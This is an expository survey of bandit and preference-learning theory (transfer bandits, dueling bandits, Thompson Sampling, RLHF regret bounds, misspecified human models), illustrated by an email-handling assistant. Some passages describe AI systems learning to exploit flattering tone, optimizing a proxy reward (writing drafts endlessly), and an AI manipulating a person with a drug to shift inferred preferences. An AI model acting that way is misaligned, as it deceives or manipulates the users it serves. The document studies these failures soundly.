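Developers may claim that a user is similar to earlier users, instead of claiming to know how satisfied she could be. *Transfer Learning in Bandits from Unknown Adaptive Policies* (Prevost, Mathieu and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when this claim is false. For each action, the agent starts with data from a related task and a number L. It assumes that the action's mean reward in the new task differs from its mean reward in the old one by less than L.

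Their algorithm, KL-UCB-Transfer, computes the highest value that the old and new data together allow for each action, then takes the action for which this value is largest, instead of sampling from a posterior. With enough old data, this value can't rise far above the old mean plus L. A low limit spares the agent from testing a bad action, but if the limit is low for the best action, it can keep the agent from ever finding out that the action is best.

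What happens depends on where the ceiling on the best action lies:

- If it is above that action's true mean, regret grows with log n, and old data on worse actions can reduce it.
- If it is below the true mean but above the mean of every other action, regret still grows with log n, but the guaranteed rate is worse.
- If it is at or below another action's mean, the theorem gives no guarantee that the agent will avoid that action.

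Prevost and colleagues simulated all three cases with four actions worth 0.6, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.35. They set L to 0.05 and gave the agent 500 old observations of each action. When the old mean of the best action was 0.58, the ceiling was 0.63 and the agent did well. When the old mean was 0.49, the claim was false because the real difference was 0.11. But the ceiling of 0.54 was still above the second-best action's value, and regret stayed below that of the same algorithm without old data. When the old mean was 0.40, the ceiling was 0.45, below the second-best action's value, so the agent took the second-best action almost every round. Its regret grew linearly over the 100,000 rounds, by about 0.1 per round.

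For the assistant, this could mean that earlier users disliked being asked for approval and rated it 0.40, while the new user values it at 0.6. The assistant would keep sending her replies in a daily batch worth 0.5.

Misleading old data does less harm when there is less of it. In another simulation, an ordinary bandit algorithm had collected the old data over 2,000 rounds. It had rarely tried the action that looked bad, so it left little misleading evidence about that action, and regret stayed moderate even in the severe case. Prevost and colleagues note that if the amount of old data stays fixed as n grows, regret eventually returns to the usual logarithmic rate. In the simulation with 500 observations per action, 100,000 rounds were not enough for that to happen.

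Old values that are too high are much safer. If every action did better in the old task than in the new one, the algorithm keeps its logarithmic guarantee even with L = 0. But the developers can't avoid the assumption by leaving L open. Prevost and colleagues show that an agent whose regret is guaranteed to grow slowly for every possible difference between the tasks gains nothing from the old data in the long run.

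### How much error each claim allows

Anyone assessing a strong regret bound should list the facts it relies on and compare how wrong each one could be with how much error the bound tolerates in it. The examples for the first three claims again use true means of 0.7 and 0.5.

| Claim | Condition for keeping the guarantee | Example | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ*, with the correct gap | Error smaller than half the gap | 0.6 to 0.8 | Too high: endless switching. Too low: may settle on the worse action |
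| Gap, with the correct μ* | Less than twice the true gap | Below 0.4 | May settle on the worse action |
| Only μ*, Garivier and colleagues | Never too high, and too low by less than the gap | Above 0.5, up to 0.7 | Takes both actions about equally often |
| Difference L from an earlier task, Prevost and colleagues | Old mean of the best action plus L exceeds every other action's mean | Ceiling of 0.54 for actions worth 0.6 and 0.5 | Regret can grow linearly if there is a lot of old data |

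Reward models often also assume that an action's value is a weighted sum of d features. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, show that an agent can learn efficiently if the error in this assumption is at most about Δ/√d, but not if it is larger. With a gap Δ of 0.2 and 100 features, the limit is about 0.02, ignoring constants and logarithms. Other analyses let the allowed error vary between actions. According to *Why Most Optimism Bandit Algorithms Have the Same Regret Analysis* (2025), regret stays logarithmic if the error for each action is less than half of that action's gap. The best action has a gap of zero, so the model has to value it exactly right.

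In all these cases, the tolerance depends on the true gap, which the developers usually don't know. In the two-action example, comparing predicted with actual averages would expose a claimed μ* of 0.9, but not a claim of 0.5 once the agent has settled on the worse action, because that action does average 0.5.

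## Learning from human choices instead of rewards

In every result so far, the agent observes a noisy version of the reward used to calculate its regret. Few systems that learn human preferences can observe that reward. As Li, Zhao and Gu note in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2024), people often find it easier to compare two responses than to score either one. Developers therefore collect comparisons and infer the reward from them. A bandit problem with this kind of feedback is called a dueling bandit.

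### What a comparison reveals

Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model. If r(a) is the reward of response a, the model says that a person prefers a to b with probability

P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If waiting for approval is worth 0.8 to the user and replying immediately is worth 0.3, she chooses waiting with probability σ(0.5), or about 62 percent.

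The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 0.5 and 0 would produce the same choices as rewards of −2 and −2.5. Regret also depends only on differences, so the assistant can find the best option without knowing the rewards' absolute values. But it can't tell whether the best option is any good unless doing nothing is also an option. Without that option, the user's comparisons between ten ways of handling her correspondence would look the same even if all ten left her worse off than no reply. For the same reason, knowing the best mean reward μ* no longer helps the assistant recognize the best action.

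Some versions of the model multiply the difference by a number β that measures how consistently the person chooses. If β is unknown, only the product can be inferred from her choices. A consistent person with β = 2 and a difference of 0.25 chooses like a less consistent one with β = ½ and a difference of 1.

An agent that sees rewards can learn without a likelihood. MOSS, for example, only averages the rewards from each action. An agent that learns from human comparisons can infer rewards only by assuming something about how people choose, so its likelihood is a theory of human choice.

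Developers can test parts of that theory. Under the Bradley–Terry model, odds multiply, so a user who prefers A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 must prefer A to C by 4 to 1. But if something irrelevant adds the same amount to a response's appeal in every comparison, the odds still multiply, so this test doesn't detect it and the model treats the extra appeal as reward.

### Posterior sampling over reward models

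Thompson Sampling carries over to comparisons with one change, which is that the agent needs two responses. A round goes as follows:

1. The agent receives a prompt and a set of possible responses.
2. It draws a reward model from its posterior and picks the response which that model scores highest.
3. It draws a second reward model independently and picks that model's best response.
4. It asks the person which of the two she prefers.
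5. It updates its posterior, using the probability that each reward model gave to her choice.

Because the two draws are independent, the assistant can end up comparing an action with itself and learning nothing from the answer. Agents that observe rewards don't have this problem. The earlier user's values are θ₂, to which the prior gives only 1 percent. When the assistant saw its rewards, it needed about eight rounds to reach even odds. With comparisons, both draws are θ₁ in 98 percent of the early rounds, and the assistant compares action 1, which θ₁ favours, with itself.

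The assistant compares action 1 with action 2 only about once in 50 rounds at first. Each comparison moves the log odds by 0.5, in the right direction 62 percent of the time. Even if her first nine choices all favoured action 2, the assistant would need about 134 rounds on average to bring the odds close to even. Counting each round's loss as the average shortfall of its two responses, she would lose about 64 units of value over those rounds, compared with 4 when the assistant saw its rewards. Her actual average loss is higher, because 38 percent of the comparisons favour the wrong action. Learning from comparisons makes an easy case resemble Liu and Li's hard one, where the favoured action provides no information.

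The choice of the second response therefore matters a great deal. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) chooses it by different rules depending on the goal. If real users will read the responses, each should be the best response under a sampled reward model. If the only goal is to gather information, the second response should be the one whose comparison with the first has the most uncertain outcome.

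*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) blends a rule that favours strong rivals with one that favours uncertain ones. On a two-dimensional test function, an equal blend needed the fewest comparisons. In the θ₂ example, even picking the second response at random from the ten would yield about 0.037 nats of evidence per round, enough to reach even odds in about 125 rounds on average. But the user would receive a random response in every pair for as long as the assistant did this.

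### Ensembles and epistemic neural networks

These methods need samples from a posterior over reward models. Nobody can compute that posterior exactly for a reward model with billions of parameters, so developers use substitutes.

The simplest way to approximate the posterior is with an ensemble. Developers train many reward models on the same data, using different random starting points or random weights on the data. The models' predictions tend to be similar where there are many comparisons and to differ where there are few. Picking one model at random approximates a draw from the posterior.

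Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, fit a new reward model for each draw instead. They keep each new comparison with probability 0.75 and each older one with probability 0.6, add random noise to the prior, and fit the model to the remaining comparisons. Cercola and colleagues fit one model and place a normal distribution around its best parameters, whose width depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters change. To limit computation, they do this only for the parameters in the last layer, of which there are about 512.

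An epistemic neural network puts an ensemble inside one network. It takes an extra input Z, and changing Z changes the reward function. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) builds one from a nine-billion-parameter language model, which turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, and 100 small networks, which each turn that list into a reward. Each small network is the sum of a random part that never changes and a part that learns from comparisons. The fixed random parts keep the 100 rewards different where there are no data to make them similar. The small networks add less than 5 percent to the number of parameters.

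A substitute of this kind can exclude the user's true values even if the prior only gave them too little probability. If an agent picks among 100 networks with equal probability, it can't give any hypothesis a positive probability below 1 percent. If the networks were independent draws from a prior that gives the user's values a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one matched her values would be only about 10 percent. Training can move a network towards values that none of them started with, but nothing guarantees this, and networks built on the same language model can share its mistakes.

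### What the guarantees assume

Li and colleagues bound the regret for each user separately. They assume that users choose according to the Bradley–Terry model and that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Their algorithm's regret grows as d√n, apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in the worst case.

Unlike the five steps above, their method gives each comparison only a quarter of its usual weight and adds a small bonus for reward models under which some response is much better than the rival one. In their simulations the method did well even without this bonus, but the guarantee depends on it.

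The constants in the limit are large. With 10 features, rewards between −1 and 1, and a uniform prior, the limit on the user's loss after 10,000 rounds is about 257,000, while the most the user could lose is 20,000. The limit falls below the maximum possible loss only after about 4.5 million rounds.

A more general version of the theorem drops the weighted sum. If p is the prior weight on reward models very close to the true one, the regret bound grows with √log(1/p). For p = 0.001, that factor is about 2.6, compared with about 32 for the √(1/p) in Liu and Li's result for plain Thompson Sampling. If p is zero, the bound is infinite. The theorem assumes that the true reward model is in the class.

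Feng and Fu (2025), in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation*, study tasks that take several steps, where the person compares two complete attempts. In each round, the agent draws one function that predicts the value of every action in every situation and uses it to choose actions. The person then compares this attempt with one by the previous round's policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions). Feng and Fu prove that regret grows as √n, with further factors for the number of steps and the complexity of the class of functions.

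Their proof uses the same step as Bubeck and Liu's, and that step requires a correct prior. The result is therefore a bound on Bayesian regret, and it protects a user whose values are unlikely under the prior no better than the 14√(nK) bound did. The result also requires the agent to know the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities.

The class of functions must also contain every function that could be the truth and the averages that come up during learning. Adding those averages can make the class much larger. Feng and Fu point out that a finite set of hypotheses can grow so much that the bound becomes linear in n.

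Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning, a method from Agnihotri and colleagues, aims instead to deliver a single good policy at the end of learning. In each round, it draws two reward models and two models of how the world responds, then runs the best policy under each pair, and a person judges which attempt was better. The theorem limits only the shortfall of the final policy, which shrinks roughly as 1/√K after K rounds, and doesn't count the user's losses while the agent is learning. This suits a developer who trains a model with paid raters before releasing it, but not an assistant that learns while it handles somebody's correspondence.

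| Guarantee | Loss that it limits | Averages over a prior? | True reward in the class? | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Average shortfall of both responses, summed over rounds | No | Yes | Bradley–Terry choices; known features in the main theorem; added bonus for optimistic models |
| Feng and Fu | Shortfall of both attempts, summed over rounds | Yes | Yes | Known choice function; correct prior; exact posterior; perfect planning |
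| Agnihotri and colleagues | Shortfall of the final policy only | Yes | Yes | Bradley–Terry choices; known features; known rater competence |

### Why greedy sampling can be enough

Developers who train language models rarely maximize the inferred reward alone. They also subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The agent maximizes

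expected reward − (1/η) × KL(its policy ‖ reference policy),

where a larger η means a weaker penalty. Under this objective, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the agent needs neither posterior sampling nor an exploration bonus. It can fit the single best reward model, act on it as if it were true, and still have regret that grows only as log n.

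The greedy agent in the earlier bandit example got stuck because it stopped trying the other actions. The penalty prevents that. For any reward function r, the best policy gives response a a probability proportional to

(reference probability of a) × e^(η·r(a)).

With rewards between 0 and 1, this probability is always between e^(−η) and e^η times the reference probability. Even under a wrong reward model, the best policy can therefore produce every response that the reference policy can, so the agent keeps collecting the data that could correct the model. In each round, the algorithm compares a response from its current policy with one from the reference policy.

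The result still assumes that the class contains the true preference model. A second version of the theorem doesn't need the Bradley–Terry model because it works directly with the probability that a person prefers one response to another. It therefore also allows circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Regret here is the shortfall on the penalized objective, which can be very different from what the user loses. Suppose the reference policy picks each of the ten ways of handling messages equally often, and action 2 is worth 0.8 to the user and the others 0.3. With η = 1, the best penalized policy takes action 2 only about 15 percent of the time. An assistant that follows it perfectly has zero regret, yet the user loses 0.42 per round, or about 4,200 over 10,000 rounds. With η = 10 she would lose only about 290 over those rounds, but the bound's factor of e^η would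 be about 22,000. The theorem also leaves out the responses from the reference policy, although the user has to read those too.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Zhang, Tang and colleagues argue that relying on a policy's own randomness is provably inefficient when good responses rarely come up by chance, and they add a bonus for comparisons unlike those the agent has already seen. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the greedy guarantee, which is weakest where good responses are rare. Suppose the reference policy produces the only good response once in a million tries, and that response is worth 1 while the rest are worth 0. For the best penalized policy to produce it half the time, η must be about 14, which makes e^η about a million. Zhang and colleagues also rely on strong assumptions, including Bradley–Terry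 choices, a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a finite class that contains the true reward.

### Experiments with simulated people

In the largest experiment on exploration in this setting, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters on up to 200,000 prompts. The model wrote sixteen responses to each prompt, and the algorithm selected for comparison the pair whose predicted result varied most across its 100 reward networks. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the algorithm matched standard offline training on 200,000. Part of this gain came from updating the model during data collection, which helped even without any measure of uncertainty.

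Extrapolating from fitted curves, they also project a 1,000-fold gain, with a million comparisons achieving what would otherwise take a billion. A million is five times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and a billion is 5,000 times that number.

The algorithm picks the pair of responses whose comparison should be most informative, so it avoids comparing a response with itself. It isn't Thompson Sampling, which would pick the best response under a sampled reward model, so the experiment provides little evidence about the regret of an agent that samples from its posterior.

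The comparisons came from a simulator rather than from people. A reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, trained on real human feedback, scored both responses, and one was then chosen at random with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula. Asghari and colleagues argue that using such a complex simulator makes the results more likely to carry over to people. The experiment does test whether a smaller model can learn a reward function that it may be unable to represent exactly. But the learner assumes the same Bradley–Terry formula that generates the choices, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people choose in some other way. The simulator also scores the final model, so learning the simulator's errors counts as success.

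This design is common. The language-model experiment in *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) also treats the output of a trained reward model as the truth and simulates preferences from it. Li and colleagues simulated choices with the same logistic formula their algorithm assumes. In their test, with 32 options and 2,500 rounds, their method had clearly lower regret than earlier methods.

Agnihotri (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, ran Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning with wrong values for the rater's competence and with a wrong model of how the rater behaves. Performance fell as the errors grew, but the method still beat the alternatives. This is encouraging for moderate errors, but the experiment doesn't cover a rater who consistently prefers what is worse for her.

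### When asking is a separate action

So far the agent has received an answer in every round without giving up any reward. Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, study an agent that has to decide when to ask a person about their preferences. The agent has N ordinary actions, each of which produces outcome 1 with unknown probability φ and outcome 0 otherwise. For each action, the person has an unknown preference θ between 0 and 1. The reward is θ after outcome 1 and 1 − θ after outcome 0. The agent sees the outcome but never the reward. To learn about an action's θ, it has to ask the person a question about that action. Asking gives a reward of −1, and the person answers yes with probability θ.

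A Thompson Sampling agent never asks the person a question, for the same reason that the Thompson Sampling seller never chose the middle price. Asking is not the best action under any hypothesis, because it has a reward of -1 and every ordinary action has an expected reward of at least 0. The agent can learn exactly what each action does and still not learn what the person wants.

Jeon and Van Roy state that the agent then picks among the ordinary actions uniformly at random. With more than two actions, this is exactly true only at the start, because the agent later favours actions whose outcomes have become predictable. Regret still grows in proportion to n, as they conclude, because without any answers the agent's beliefs about every θ stay centred on ½, and whatever it chooses earns ½ on average. With ten actions, the best one is worth about 0.76 on average, so the agent loses about 0.26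 per round, or 2,600 over 10,000 rounds.

Information-directed sampling fixes this by taking the value of information into account. In each round the agent chooses its action probabilities to minimize

(expected regret)² ÷ (expected information gained).

Asking a question that adds to regret can make this ratio smaller if the agent learns enough from the answer. Jeon and Van Roy prove that regret then grows no faster than n^(3/4), apart from a logarithmic factor. For ten ordinary actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 177,000, far above the largest possible loss of 20,000. In their simulations with 16 actions, regret grew roughly as √n.

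They also show that asking at fixed intervals leads to linear regret, but over a limited horizon it can still be worthwhile. If the ten-action agent asked one question every 100 rounds, it would lose about 176 units over 10,000 rounds, including the reward it gives up by not acting, compared with 2,600 if it never asked.

This failure depends on users never preferring to be asked. The assistant that handles correspondence can draft a reply and wait for approval, which some users like best. As long as the prior gives such users some weight, Thompson Sampling will sometimes ask, but only because this user might enjoy being asked. It doesn't take into account what it would learn from her answer. If the developers' prior gives weight only to users who find approval requests slightly annoying, the assistant will never send one.

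### Whose reward does the bound count?

In all these theorems, the true reward is whatever function makes the choice model correct, and it doesn't have to measure the person's well-being.

Suppose waiting for approval is worth 0.8 to the user and replying immediately is worth 0.3. An immediate reply looks impressive, however, which adds 1 to its appeal whenever she compares the two, so she chooses it 62 percent of the time. A Bradley–Terry learner estimates that the immediate reply is better by 0.5, and more data will not correct this estimate. Average regret measured by the inferred reward goes to zero, while the user loses 0.5 per round, or about 5,000 over 10,000 rounds. The model fits her choices perfectly, so comparing its predictions with her choices would not reveal the error.

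Agnihotri and colleagues calculate regret from the true reward parameters θ, but their rater acts on an estimate ϑ, which has a random error of standard deviation 1/λ in each parameter. If two options differ by 0.1 in true reward and by one unit in their features, a rater with λ = 10 ranks them in the wrong order 16 percent of the time.

Asking the same rater again doesn't help, because every answer depends on the same ϑ. The paper's bound still shrinks to zero as the number of comparisons grows. That can be right only if the rater's errors don't change which policy is best. The model also assumes that errors are as likely to favour an option as to count against it, so it can't represent an appeal that misleads most people in the same direction.

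Developers can check what a regret guarantee covers by imagining a change that affects the user's choices but not her welfare, such as a more flattering tone in some replies. If that change would alter which action counts as best in the bound, the bound limits regret as measured by her choices. It then limits her own losses only to the extent that she chooses what is good for her.

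## How a prior over human values comes to be wrong

An assistant can form false beliefs about the user in many ways, such as when a flattering tone sways her choices. Some mistakes reduce the prior weight on her actual values or leave them out of the model. Others make the assistant misread what she does.

### Missing features

An agent that describes every action by a fixed list of features can only consider values that depend on those features. If the assistant's list leaves out whether the user saw a reply before it was sent, the prior excludes any user who cares about that.

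Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, measured how much such descriptions matter to an agent that uses Thompson Sampling. They asked people to rate 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper, from 0 to 100 for how ethical each action was. Other people rated how similar the actions were to each other. The agent saw only a table of similarities, not the text, and used the table to apply what it learned about one action to the others. In each of 1,000 rounds, it chose one of ten actions drawn from a set of 25 and received the average human rating of its choice plus a little noise.

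The agent took about 38 actions with an ethical rating below 50 when it used similarities that people had given, and about 594 when it used similarities based only on the number of characters in each description. On the other 25 actions, which it had not seen while learning, the figures were 18 and 438.

The noise had a standard deviation of one point on the 100-point scale, so an agent that kept a separate score for each action would know the scores almost exactly after trying all 25 once, and would take few bad actions after that. The length-based table was therefore much worse than no table. In simulations, Wynn and colleagues also found that as they corrupted the similarities more, their agents eventually did worse than ordinary Thompson Sampling, which learned about each action separately.

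Wynn and colleagues also tested similarities from 20 language models, whose correlations with the human ones ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. Models whose similarities were closer to people's generally led to higher ratings, especially on unseen actions. The results during learning were less clear. On morality, the more human-like models led to slightly more actions rated below 50, although they report that these were mostly near the cutoff and that severely bad actions were rarer. The agents saw the ratings directly, and each rating was an average over about 20 people, so the experiment tests the effect of a bad description of the world but not of a false model of the person.

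### Misread choices

An assistant that learns from behaviour needs a model of how people choose. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's actions. Many methods assume that people are Boltzmann-rational, meaning they choose each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures their consistency. With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry model. People depart from Boltzmann rationality in systematic ways, and each departure makes the likelihood wrong.

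*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a short-sighted simulated person who walks to a nearby reward because a larger one lies beyond her planning horizon. A learner that assumes she is Boltzmann rational concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more to her. In the paper's simulations, wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality did far more damage to the learner's inferences than the irrationality itself.

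Some people are mistaken about the consequences of their choices. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) show that standard methods can mistake such a misconception for a preference. For example, a user may reject approval requests because she thinks they delay every reply by a day, when the delay is really a minute. An assistant that learns from her rejections would then treat her false belief as one of her values.

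People also praise things that are only useful as means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, construct an example in which even a slight confusion of means and ends leads to severe misalignment. In a similar example, settling a matter is worth 1 to the user and takes the assistant 20 rounds, one to write a draft and 19 to negotiate. The user rates each draft 0.1 because drafts are needed to settle matters. If the assistant treats that rating as value in itself, settling matters earns 1.1 every 20 rounds, or 0.055 per round, while writing a new draft every round earns 0.1 per round. The assistant therefore writes drafts and settles nothing, so the user gets no value, although the reward function was wrong by only 0.1 per draft.

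Xing (2026) argues in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* that a weak preference can mean the options were hard to evaluate, rather than that the person was nearly indifferent. In a case study of perceptual comparisons, response times and gaze contained information, missing from the choices, about how much the options differed.

Finally, the person may not have considered every option. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because she overlooks a cheaper one with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and small portions.

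In one study, simulated people demonstrated routes across a map with lava on it, and a robot learned their preferences from the routes. The study compared five kinds of mismatch between the routes a person considered and the routes the robot assumed she had considered. Over 24 trials of each kind, the median regret was zero for all five, but the mean for the worst kind was 2.06, with a maximum of 24.7, compared with a mean of 0.23 for the next worst. In the worst kind, only the robot thought the best route was available, and the person also considered routes that the robot did not. Her choice could then be the worst route in the robot's set, which taught the robot the opposite of what she wanted. In one case it learned to prefer long routes through lava.

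The correspondence assistant would make this mistake if its user had never found the setting for approving replies. Every time she chose between immediate replies and a daily batch, the assistant would count the choice as evidence against approval. After enough choices, it would give approval the lowest value its hypotheses allow.

### Values that change and people who differ

Bubeck and Liu's theorem assumes that θ* stays fixed. If preferences are also fixed under every hypothesis in the prior, the prior excludes a user who changes her mind. The longer the assistant has been right about her old preferences, the more slowly it recovers after they change.

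In the earlier example, action 1 is worth 0.8 under hypothesis θ₁ and action 2 is worth 0.8 under hypothesis θ₂, with every other action worth 0.3. While θ₁ is true, each round of action 1 moves the log odds towards θ₁ by 0.53 nats on average, or about 2,670 nats after 5,000 rounds. If the user's values then switch to θ₂, each round moves the log odds back by 0.58 nats on average. The assistant needs about 4,580 more rounds to reach even odds, and the user loses about 2,290 units of value in the meantime.

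Answers can also change without any change in values. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how a rater's state during a labelling session may systematically distort her answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference. If so, an assistant that treats every answer as evidence about θ* would learn from some answers that carry no information about it.

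A prior can also be wrong because it was learned from pooled data on people with different values. Suppose half of the users value approval at 0.8 and immediate replies at 0.3, and the other half have the opposite values. Their pooled comparisons split evenly, so a model with one reward function for everybody fits equal values to the two options, even though no user is indifferent between them. Whichever option an assistant relying on this model picks, it loses an average of 0.25 per round across users, or 2,500 over 10,000 rounds.

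Some evidence suggests that differences between people also make it harder to choose informative questions. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tests several methods for picking the most informative comparisons. The paper's own method mostly matched or beat the others on simulated answers from a single source, but with real answers from a crowd, no method did better than choosing questions at random. The paper suggests that the crowd may have had several distinct kinds of preferences, but does not test this explanation.

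### Reward models that share their errors

Even a good prior does not help if the assistant samples from a poor approximation of its posterior. An ensemble used as the approximation, for example, can leave out a user whose values were unlikely but possible under the prior, and its members can all make the same mistake.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied this with real preference data in *Helping or Herding*. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models with different initial training each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on two of the tasks.

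Ensembles made use of this disagreement. On a summarization task, responses chosen with a single reward model beat those of the original language model 85.3 percent of the time, according to a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning reached 87.3 percent, and one whose members also differed in initial training reached 90 percent.

But the ensembles did not remove errors that all their members shared. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score highly with an ensemble, about 50 percent of its answers contained lists, compared with 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. This probably happened because all the reward models extrapolated in the same way to responses unlike those in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues warn that this may also happen with epistemic neural networks.

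*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, a language model trained on the ensemble's average reward converges to what the average over all possible members would produce. This is the best result if the members are right on average, but any bias they share remains. Suppose every member overrates an action by 0.2 and also has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Averaging 100 members reduces the standard deviation of the independent error to 0.03 but leaves the 0.2 unchanged.

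Thompson Sampling draws one member of the ensemble instead of averaging them all, but neither method corrects an error that every member shares. The agent explores because its draws differ, and a shared error is the same in every draw, so it doesn't lead the agent to explore.

Some shared errors come from the language model underlying the reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading open-weight reward models. Those based on Llama favoured language about agency, and those based on Gemma favoured language about communion, or connection with others. The difference remained when the preference data and fine-tuning were identical. Every member of an ensemble built on one such base model would probably have the same bias.

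### Different values can produce the same choices

Developers can have difficulty even when the model contains no false assumptions. Suppose the assistant considers two explanations of the user's choices between immediate replies and approval. In the first, her choices reflect her values, while in the second, impatience adds 1 to the appeal of an immediate reply whenever she has to choose.

| | Value of immediate replies | Value of approval | Bias towards immediate replies | Chooses immediate replies | Better action |
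|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 62% | Immediate replies |
| Impatient | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 | 62% | Approval |

Her choices are equally probable under both explanations, so updating on them doesn't change the odds between the two. If the prior puts 90 percent on the first explanation, the posterior still does after a million choices. Thompson Sampling then sends immediate replies in 90 percent of rounds forever. If the user is impatient, she loses 0.45 per round, or 4,500 over 10,000 rounds.

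In statistical terms, her values are not identifiable from these data. This can happen even when the prior describes the population perfectly and the likelihood is correct, so checking for false assumptions would not reveal the problem. Bubeck and Liu's theorem doesn't apply because it requires the agent to observe the reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that preferring simpler explanations of a person's behaviour is not enough for an assistant to learn both her values and how she makes choices.

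If impatience wears off overnight, the assistant can get more useful evidence by asking her the next day which option she would have preferred. An impatient user would then choose approval 62 percent of the time, and about 18 answers would bring the odds to even. But the developers have to assume that the impatience wears off, and her original choices can't confirm this.

### Is a prior over preferences any use?

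In the forum post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, Stuart Armstrong argues that such a prior is "of little use" by itself and that almost the entire problem is how to update it. In his example, an AI assumes that a person knows what she values and acts on it more or less rationally. If the AI gives her heroin and she asks for more, this assumption implies that she values heroin. The AI needs a joint prior over values and behaviour, which would already contain the assumptions needed to separate the two.

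Rohin Shah replied that this kind of manipulation requires two separate systems, one that estimates values by a fixed rule and another that learns to exploit that rule. In an assistance game, one agent does both, and a Bayesian agent cannot expect to move its own beliefs in a direction it chooses.

For example, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she values the drug. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance she would ask for more if she values it, and a 10 percent chance if she does not. A request would raise its belief that she values the drug to 50 percent, and no request would lower it to 1.2 percent. The average of these two beliefs, weighted by the probability the agent gives each result, is still 10 percent. The agent may test the drug, but it has no reason to use the drug to change its own beliefs.

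However, this calculation uses the agent's own likelihood. If the drug makes everyone ask for more, three requests still raise the agent's belief from 10 to 98.8 percent. Shah accepts that an agent with a false model of people would learn the wrong preferences and act on them. His argument therefore rules out deliberate self-deception but does not protect the user. He also points out that the reward function in an assistance game stays fixed within an episode, so the game cannot represent a person who starts to want heroin only after taking it.

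Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that preferences are the wrong target because they don't capture the full meaning of people's values, and some values may not be comparable on a single scale. In their view, AI systems should follow standards suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and the people affected would negotiate those standards. If Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are right, there may be no θ* for any prior to contain, and regret would not be well defined. A developer can accept part of this objection and still use a reward function for narrow choices, such as how quickly to answer routine mail.

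### How much harm do small errors do?

A small error in a learner's assumptions can make it badly wrong about what a person values. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that they rank all possible policies in the same order. They prove that if the learner is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how actions change the world, it can infer a reward function at a distance of about 0.5 from the true one, which means the two are almost unrelated.

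Suppose an action loses 90,000 units of reward now and returns 100,000 in the next round. A person who values next-round rewards at 90 percent of present ones is indifferent to it. A learner that assumes 91 percent values the return at 91,000, so it has to explain her indifference by overestimating the immediate loss by 1,000. That error can be far larger than anything else she cares about.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also prove that a tiny error in the human model can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but their example needs a person whose behaviour deviates at exactly the actions in the data. If instead the probabilities of her actions vary smoothly enough with her values, in a sense called strong log-concavity, then

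expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour),

where c measures the strength of this condition. A better human model then guarantees a lower limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues tested this in simple simulated worlds and in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. They collected landing attempts from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They then blended a near-optimal model of play with a model of these people, and the inferred reward became more accurate as the human model's share grew.

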